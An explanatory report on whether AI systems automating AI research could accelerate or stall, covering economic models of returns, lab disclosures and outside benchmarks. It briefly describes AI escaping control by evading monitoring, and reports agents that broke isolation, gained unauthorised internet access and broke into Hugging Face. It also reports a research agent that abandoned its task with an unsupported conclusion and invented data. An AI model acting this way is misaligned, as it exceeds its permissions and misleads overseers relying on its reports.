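# Could recursive self-improvement in AI research stall before it becomes dangerous?

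## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as a stall?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback process in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. For decades it was a thought experiment, but it is now partly ordinary practice. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, and those companies are trying to automate the rest of their research too. Chan, Winter and colleagues think the process could compress years of AI progress into months or less (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Other researchers expect it to run into some limit first. Few people in the debate doubt that the feedback exists, but there is disagreement about how strong it is and how long it can last.

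### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company wants to train its next model more efficiently. It gives the problem to an agent, an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The agent proposes a change to the training method, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. Several attempts fail and one works. Engineers check the successful change and build it into the full-scale training run, and the resulting model is better than one trained the old way on the same chips. The company then puts copies of the new model to work on research. They finish tasks the previous model could not and need less help from people, so the next useful change arrives sooner.

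The improvement can also be a model that is no smarter but needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more copies of it. Either way, the research workforce grows. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

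Research labour, the thinking and engineering work, is only one input to AI research. When AI systems do this work, they use inference compute, the computing power that runs trained models. Testing their ideas takes experiment compute. The full-scale run that produces a model for actual use takes training compute and data, such as text, code, worked examples and practice problems. A company has a limited number of chips at any moment, so chip time spent running AI researchers is unavailable for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

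Software progress means improvement in algorithms, data and methods that gets more capability from the same computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, by 2026 developers needed about 700 times less computing power to match the language model GPT-2 than they did when it came out in 2019.

Better chips also raise AI capability, and AI already helps to design them, but that loop is much slower. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives timescales of decades for developing a new technology for printing circuits on chips, months for improving the main phase of a model's training, and seconds for redesigning the software that surrounds a finished model. Most of the argument therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Better AI also earns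 money that pays for more chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to work more slowly.

### From Good's argument to a measurable quantity

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument doesn't justify "unquestionably", because it shows only that the machine could design one better machine. It doesn't establish how much better that machine would be, or how much harder the next improvement would be to find.

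Ord recounts how the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff turned the idea into simple arithmetic in 1985. Suppose AI takes over making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series is over after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The sum works only if the time for each step shrinks towards zero, and he thinks it highly unlikely that any real research loop could do that.

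Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the subject as a question about returns, or how much further improvement a given improvement produces. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. They raised k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, by drawing out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time. At first, the neutron level climbed after each pull and then settled. Once k passed one, reaching only 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down.

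If each neutron in a reactor produces k new neutrons on average, and k is below one, a chain that starts with a single neutron produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That is two neutrons at k = 0.5 and ten at k = 0.9. Feedback below the threshold can therefore multiply an outside input many times over and still die away when the input ends. An AI research loop might likewise multiply what human researchers achieve without ever being able to run on its own. Yudkowsky said explicitly that the reactor is not evidence about AI. He used it to name three outcomes, with k below one giving an "intelligence fizzle", k slightly above one an "intelligence combustion", and k far above one an intelligence explosion.

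Economists have since tried to work out the equivalent of k for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues trace their work to a 2017 paper on automation and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and to a model of AI progress that Tom Davidson published in 2023. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. They estimate that the loop is currently too weak for that, though it is getting stronger. The estimate is very rough because they had almost no direct evidence on the most important number, how much a more capable model adds to research effort.

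### One term, several meanings

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects definitions of the term and related terms from Good's paper onwards, and they differ greatly in how much they require. In 2007 Yudkowsky expected "true" recursive self-improvement only from a machine that had already reached general intelligence. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which productivity gains at AI laboratories compound.

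The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" can shift within weeks. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied the term to Anthropic's statement that AI was "contributing to speeding up" AI research. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Clark and Marina Favaro, reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and added that no such system existed yet. Researchers at METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, have noted another usage, in which the feedback must be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

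Strictly defined, recursive self-improvement requires an AI that builds its successor alone. This definition excludes a loop that gets stuck because it still needs people, which is one of the main ways to stall. Ord uses the term far more broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where AI does all of it, and gains that quickly fizzle out. The broader sense is more useful here, so this report uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the feedback by which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, with any degree of human involvement.

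*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 research papers partly by who checks the improvements. A person may review every change, automatic tests may judge the changes while people audit the outcome, or the system may generate, judge and apply its own changes with no human review. People in the field call this last arrangement "closing the loop". Nearly all the papers describe automatic tests with human audits. But published papers are poor evidence of what the most advanced laboratories are doing, as Chen and colleagues point out.

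### Three kinds of stall

A stall is the point at which the feedback stops accelerating progress, though progress may continue, even quite fast. For example, people working alone might need twelve months to double software efficiency, and the next doubling might take eight months with AI help. In an explosion, doubling times would keep shrinking for a long time. This could fail to happen in three broad ways.

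The loop may never close, because people remain essential to it. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, but nothing could go forward until people had done the other tenth at their usual speed, research would run at most ten times faster, however good the AI became at its share. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into a mild case of it, when AI began writing much more code and human review became the bottleneck. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post by Yudkowsky, gives a related example, in which a man buys a $10,000 bond and plans to spend the $500 it pays each year. He is better off every year, but his gains don't compound because he doesn't reinvest the money. Similarly, an AI assistant that made researchers faster without leading to better assistants would provide a benefit that didn't compound.

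Progress may also accelerate and then fade, so that the doublings take eight months, then six, then ten, then twenty. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and think spurts are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose a training run consists of two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the run would still need half its original computing power, and AI could reduce it no further. Gains also run out when a process has little room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can become at most twice as efficient.

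The remaining possibility is that progress settles at a faster but steady pace, with the doubling time falling to perhaps three months and staying there. Yudkowsky once found this hard to believe. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that a process capable of improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for a runaway takeoff, when turned on itself. The simplest economic models give him some support, because growth in them stays constant only if opposing forces balance exactly. Ord plausibly replies that a laboratory probably needs some minimum time to design, train and test a new generation of AI. If every generation improves on the last by the same proportion, and the generations cannot come any faster, growth will be exponential at a high but constant rate. He expects it to flatten later, when capability nears some ceiling, so a single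 run of progress could first hold steady and then fade.

The categories overlap because fading and holding steady describe how progress changes over time, while the continuing need for people is a cause. If that need keeps the loop from ever closing, progress could either fade or hold steady.

It can also be hard to tell whether a stall has happened. Ord notes that the same progress in computer chess looks roughly linear in Elo points, the standard rating scale, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Cunningham and colleagues discuss at length the possibility that software efficiency keeps accelerating while the broader abilities that matter to the economy do not. Anyone who claims a stall should therefore specify what has stalled. Even if self-improvement did stall, older sources of progress would remain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power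 used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and most of that growth did not depend on AI systems doing research.

### Why the order of stall and danger matters

"Dangerous capability" covers several abilities that need not arrive together. One is giving serious help to someone who wants to attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. Another is automating AI research, which injures nobody directly but could bring the other dangers forward and leave fewer people in a position to notice a fault. A third is escaping human control, for instance by evading monitoring and continuing to run on computers outside the developer's reach. Chan and colleagues describe an early warning from 2026, when OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message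 board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A stall protects people only from abilities that AI has not yet reached when it happens. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, but says that of the futures it describes, this one would give governments and societies the most time to adapt. It also expects major changes even if AI never improved past its mid-2026 level. In the first weeks of a defensive project, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and patching them became harder than finding them. An attacker could use the same skill. A stall in the summer of 2026 would arguably have come too late to prevent cyber misuse, at least, though it might have come early enough to prevent a lasting escape from human control.

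How quickly AI improves before a stall matters, as well as where it stalls. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and then given to people one at a time. Ord adds that larger jumps between one model and the next would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. Even an acceleration that faded after a year could use up the time people needed to prepare.

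## What decides whether the feedback loop speeds up or dies out?

Each improvement in AI software brings the next one closer by making the AI researchers better or more numerous, but it also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain tend to be harder to find. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of gains that developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

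Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the feedback loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. The two researchers need three months, and then four researchers need four and a half, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and the total never exceeds eight months. The loop speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and dies out if it takes more.

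### The standard model

Economists describe this contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI research, it reads:

rate of software progress = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of software, L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The duplication penalty, λ, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the benefit of extra researchers remains when they work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5, they make about 1.4 times as much, because they partly repeat one another's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The proportional growth rate of software is δ · L^λ · A^(−β), so at β = 1, each doubling of software halves the growth rate that a given research workforce can achieve.

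While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, L depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting L = c · A, where c depends on the number of chips, gives a growth rate of δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β). As software improves, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, because the exponent is then positive, and slows down if λ is smaller. The condition for acceleration is usually stated as r > 1, where r = λ/β is known as the returns to research. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

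This version assumes that doubling A exactly doubles research labour. Labour could more than double if doubling A also made each AI researcher better at the job. Tadepalli allows for this by writing L = c · A^η, which changes the condition to λη/β > 1.

If β = 1, λ = 0.8 and η = 1.5, then r = 1.2. Doubling the software multiplies research labour by about 2.8. Because some of that labour duplicates other work, it produces only 2.3 times as much progress, and ideas are now twice as hard to find, so the growth rate rises by only 15%. Each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first takes a month, all the later ones together take less than seven months, however many there are. If instead β = 1, λ = 0.7 and η = 1, then r = 0.7. Doubling the software doubles research labour, which produces only 1.6 times as much progress, while ideas become twice as hard to find, so growth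 slows. Each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, and if the first takes a month, the tenth takes six and a half.

Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches the physical limits of what a fixed set of chips can do, and to reach zero at those limits, so the finite total doesn't mean that software would become infinitely good within eight months. But Eth and Davidson see no good reason for those limits to lie just above the level of a human researcher, so an acceleration might go a long way before stopping.

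Software could also improve a lot in the first year even if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The example sets λ at 1, which makes β about 1.43, so progress fades faster than in the calculation above and each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Even so, software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that very roughly to the recent yearly improvement in AI from all sources, including more and better chips, but this improvement would start from AI that could already do all of AI research.

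### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated loop, so researchers estimate r from years when people did the research. If software improved at a steady pace while research effort grew at a steady pace, the added effort must have just offset the rising difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled twice in the time it took effort to double once, r would be 2.

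The best data come from computer chess. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, record how much stronger each new version plays and how many tests they ran to produce it. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, summarises a 2024 study in which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used those records to estimate r at 0.83. The standard error was 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1. The study's central estimates for four other fields ranged from 1.1 for linear programming, a method for solving planning problems, to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. But each of those estimates uses a single average growth rate, and Epoch AI gives them less weight than the chess estimate.

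These values are high compared with most research. Epoch AI puts r at about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole. Computer hardware is the main exception. Davidson has estimated its historical r at about 7, although that may be somewhat too high.

Forethought's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4. Eth and Davidson start with the estimates for individual fields and raise them, perhaps twofold for techniques that multiply the gains from better training, such as running a model faster, and perhaps twofold again for new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because some of the past gains may have depended on developers' growing computing power. The adjustments in both directions are informed guesses, and the final range doesn't settle whether the loop speeds up or dies out.

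*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models, using growth in published papers to measure research effort. Tadepalli lists its central figure as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, which taken alone favours an explosion. But Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power, and the growth rates they give imply a value just under 1.

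### Why the estimates are weak

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort, because researchers on language models borrow heavily from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by work on computer vision, which a count of language papers would leave out. Counting one company's staff also leaves out the university research the company learned from. Ho and Whitfill think academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside companies, so including it would raise r.

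Measurements of progress are even less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by Anson Ho, collects estimates of how many times less computing power developers need each year to train a model of a given ability. Including margins of error, the estimates run from 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 2.1 at his best guess and anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6 across that range, so uncertainty about this one number is enough to change whether the loop is predicted to speed up or die out.

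Ho also says the estimates may be too high because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Part of the measured progress may therefore have come from training bigger models with existing ideas. With a fixed number of chips, that source of progress would run out. After the review, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion was less likely than before, though still possible.

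Most of the studies also measure a different kind of efficiency from the one in the model. In the simple version of the loop, the workforce grows because AI becomes cheaper to run. The computer vision figures measure how much cheaper AI becomes to train, and the figures for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measure how much experience the system needs. Epoch AI warns that the threshold of 1 doesn't always have its usual meaning for such measures.

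Even perfect data would leave doubts about the equation. Jones built it for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated laboratory might multiply its workforce many times over within a few years. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen at once, so a sudden increase in AI researchers produces an almost instant increase in progress. Ho and Whitfill point out that in a real laboratory, these researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. If experiment compute made up two-thirds of research input and couldn't grow, the effective value of r would fall to a third of its original value, and all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates would be below 1. That correction assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments. If it couldn't, no value of r would be high enough for the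 feedback loop to speed up.

### Can enough weak researchers replace a strong one?

The standard model also adds all research labour into one total, which means that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the model were right, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford. Likewise, enough copies of a mediocre AI could do the work of any better one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that it cannot do at all.

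In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work it produces on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. Under these slightly unusual definitions, an AI that could already do a coding task and now writes better code with the same compute has become more efficient, not more capable. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Tadepalli sets σ below 1, which means that the scarcer input limits the result.

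Efficiency alone isn't enough, because people still have to do the tasks that AI can't. If AI can do a share α of the work, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research output above 1/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)) times what people could achieve alone. At σ = 0, automating 90% of the tasks gives a tenfold maximum, the same as Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the maximum is about 370 times. The limit may therefore be mild or severe, depending on σ, which researchers know only roughly. In either case, AI can raise the limit only by learning to do more of the tasks.

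Capability alone isn't enough either. An AI that can do more tasks but needs as much computing power to run as before has to divide the same supply among more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows.

An explosion therefore needs two separate returns to exceed 1, and the smaller one determines how fast progress accelerates in the long run. The efficiency returns are λη/β, as before. The capability returns are λμ/((1−σ)β), where μ is the percentage by which the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks when A rises by 1%. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though that share never reaches zero, provided it shrinks fast enough. Forethought's analysis instead starts from full automation.

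Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by combining four measures of efficiency. The most relevant is the price of achieving a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year after removing the effect of better hardware. Together, the four measures suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, meaning that doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

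Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to more computing power, and gets capability returns of 3.45.

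That looks well above 1, but it is based on the assumption that length alone makes a task hard to automate. Deciding which experiment to run next might take a good researcher an hour and still be harder for AI than a week of routine programming. METR also chose its tasks to test AI models, and those tasks may not resemble the mix of work inside a laboratory. Tadepalli's 95% range for the capability returns, 0.60 to 8.22, includes values low enough for the feedback loop to die out.

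To see how much the uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition in 7%, and both in the other 7%. Tadepalli says that 49% is "not the probability" of an explosion. The figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, which comes from years when AI did little of the research.

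The simulations are more informative about which condition is likely to fail. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs combined. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress did.

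Tadepalli's model includes only inference compute, not the compute needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of either cannot stop the simulated loop, though it might well stop a real one. If AI became far better than any person at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, the model would represent this only as a gain in efficiency, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

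### Following the loop link by link

Cunningham and colleagues take a different approach and ask how strong the loop is while people are still doing much of the work. They break it into separate effects and measure each as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. More efficient software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort makes software more efficient. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these effects. Progress in software can keep accelerating without more people or chips if:

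returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

They put the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. With returns of 1, the loop keeps going only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

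The available evidence suggests about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments to run. Even a fourfold gain, compounded over 16 points, is only about 9% a point.

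This is decent evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself over that period, but the margin is smaller than it looks. The threshold depends on the returns to research. If Ho is right that software efficiency improves tenfold a year, those returns are about 2 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. An average over 16 points also hides any recent strengthening. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow with capability, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

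A weak loop today is consistent with the estimates that put r above 1. Those estimates apply once AI does all the research, when each gain in efficiency would add proportionally to the whole workforce. At present, a gain adds only to the part of the work that AI does.

In a note for METR about the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of its nine authors, list reasons an acceleration might die out. Data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could run short. AI might be able to improve only certain algorithms, or might become very good at AI research without improving much at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But several smaller obstacles could together stall the loop. Its strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so three obstacles that each weakened a different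 link by a fifth would cut it almost in half.

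## Which parts of AI research still need people?

AI systems now write most of the code at some leading laboratories, while people still choose most of the problems and check many of the results. Any task that AI can't yet do limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other tasks become.

Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to one divided by the share of the work that people still do. The limit is two when AI does half the work, ten at 90%, twenty at 95% and a hundred at 99%. Going from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the maximum speed, as much as automating the first half did. These limits assume that AI's share takes no time. If AI did 90% of a 100-day project eight times faster than people, the project would take a little over 21 days. At a hundred times faster, it would take about 11 days, and any further increase in the AI's speed would save less than a day.

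A weak link stalls the feedback loop only if people's share of the work stops shrinking. If that share halved every year, the limit on research speed would double every year, and research could keep accelerating. This is why Tadepalli's capability condition depends on how fast the share shrinks. The tenfold figure also assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. A laboratory short of good judgement might instead run more experiments to see what worked, if it had enough chips.

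Anthropic argues that research would speed up greatly even if its Claude models never learned to choose good research directions. People would spend most of their time choosing directions, which Anthropic treats as a single-digit percentage of the work, and each person would steer far more projects. Anthropic calls this "compounding acceleration". But if that share were 5% and stayed there, recursive self-improvement would stall once research was twenty times as fast as it is now.

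### What the laboratories disclose

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The figure was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The fourfold productivity gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower.

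Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic can't necessarily train its real models 52 times faster. But the results show rapid progress on tasks where someone else has set the goal.

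Anthropic compared two human researchers with a team of Claude agents on a problem in AI safety, how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. On the scale Anthropic used, 0% is the weak model's own performance and 100% is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power.

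The conditions suited the agents, however. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clearly defined score to raise. According to Anthropic's original report, the researchers picked small models to make experiments fast, and each training run took less than two hours. The agents also had roughly ten times the hours that two people work in a week. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

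OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers a wider range of everyday research. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, its agents ran for less total time than its people worked. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

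The intern needs a good deal of supervision. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and found that only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. This is only weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision about what to work on takes few words even when much depends on it. Other human tasks are clearly disappearing. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them.

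### Why code and running time are poor measures of progress

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra work also matters less than its size suggests. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists it among the jobs nobody would have done without AI, so it should not count as four years of valuable research labour.

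Running time is even harder to interpret. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of combined running time for each eight-hour human day. Eight hours spent on a dead end add as much to this total as eight hours that lead to a major improvement. If two-thirds of the running time led to nothing useful, only about one of the 3.1 agent-workdays would be useful, and people would have spent some of their own time supervising all of them.

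The number of experiments per researcher has the same weakness. It reached a record at OpenAI in August 2026, but the company's supply of computing power had also grown. OpenAI also says that as automation advances, the hardest tasks to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Measures of automated work could therefore keep rising while research as a whole approached its maximum speed.

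METR (2026) also points out that companies are more likely to report what worked. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a prompt that The Decoder describes as fairly underspecified. But Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this work. METR suggests looking instead at whether new models improve faster than before. This is closer to what matters, but it shows an acceleration only after it has happened, and someone still has to separate AI's contribution from the effects of human work and greater training compute.

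### How AI does in outside tests

Outside researchers can set the tasks themselves and report the failures. Three tests from the second half of 2026 gave AI less and less guidance about what a good result would look like.

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the part that concerns experiments. They wrote eight numerically scored research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Models and 24 human experts decided what to try, and the same separate coding agent wrote the code and ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

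Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much experiment time, on average, to reach the same score. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results, measured against the experts' scores, has doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The time models need to match an expert is therefore improving faster than their lead in final results.

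Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They used an AI judge to label 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined known components, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% changed a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for an invention to improve the results.

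*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the published technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models had never seen the paper and had no internet access, but each had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all.

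While Owen and Bye were finishing their write-up, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score, with a partial copy of the human technique, but didn't fully match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build the technique, got several bad results and abandoned it. This makes it hard to argue that AI has mastered the practical side of research and lacks only ideas. Even with the right idea, a researcher has to work out whether an experiment failed because of the idea or because of a mistake in the implementation.

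A single technique is a small sample, and Owen and Bye compared the models with a published success. Many good researchers would presumably also fail to find something as useful with the same brief and chips. The test therefore shows that these models can't reliably produce an advance of this size on demand, but not how far they are from a typical researcher.

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent research questions with no score to work toward. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional chip time to answer each question and write its own paper. Researchers from the original teams then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one paper two out of six and the other one out of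 six, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering unaided. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But when Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators in advance, nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering trouble expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable, and the original authors recognised some of their own early approaches in them.

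The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. One agent had to design a way to detect when a model that analyses tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Within fourteen hours, it tried six approaches in small experiments on artificial data and rejected them all. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist instead of trying a seventh approach. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half their budget for running the model.

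Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw most of the same failures. The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several of the lead researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the work that scored low had invented data and unsupported conclusions, so the scores don't seem to be a matter of taste.

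### Do the results conflict?

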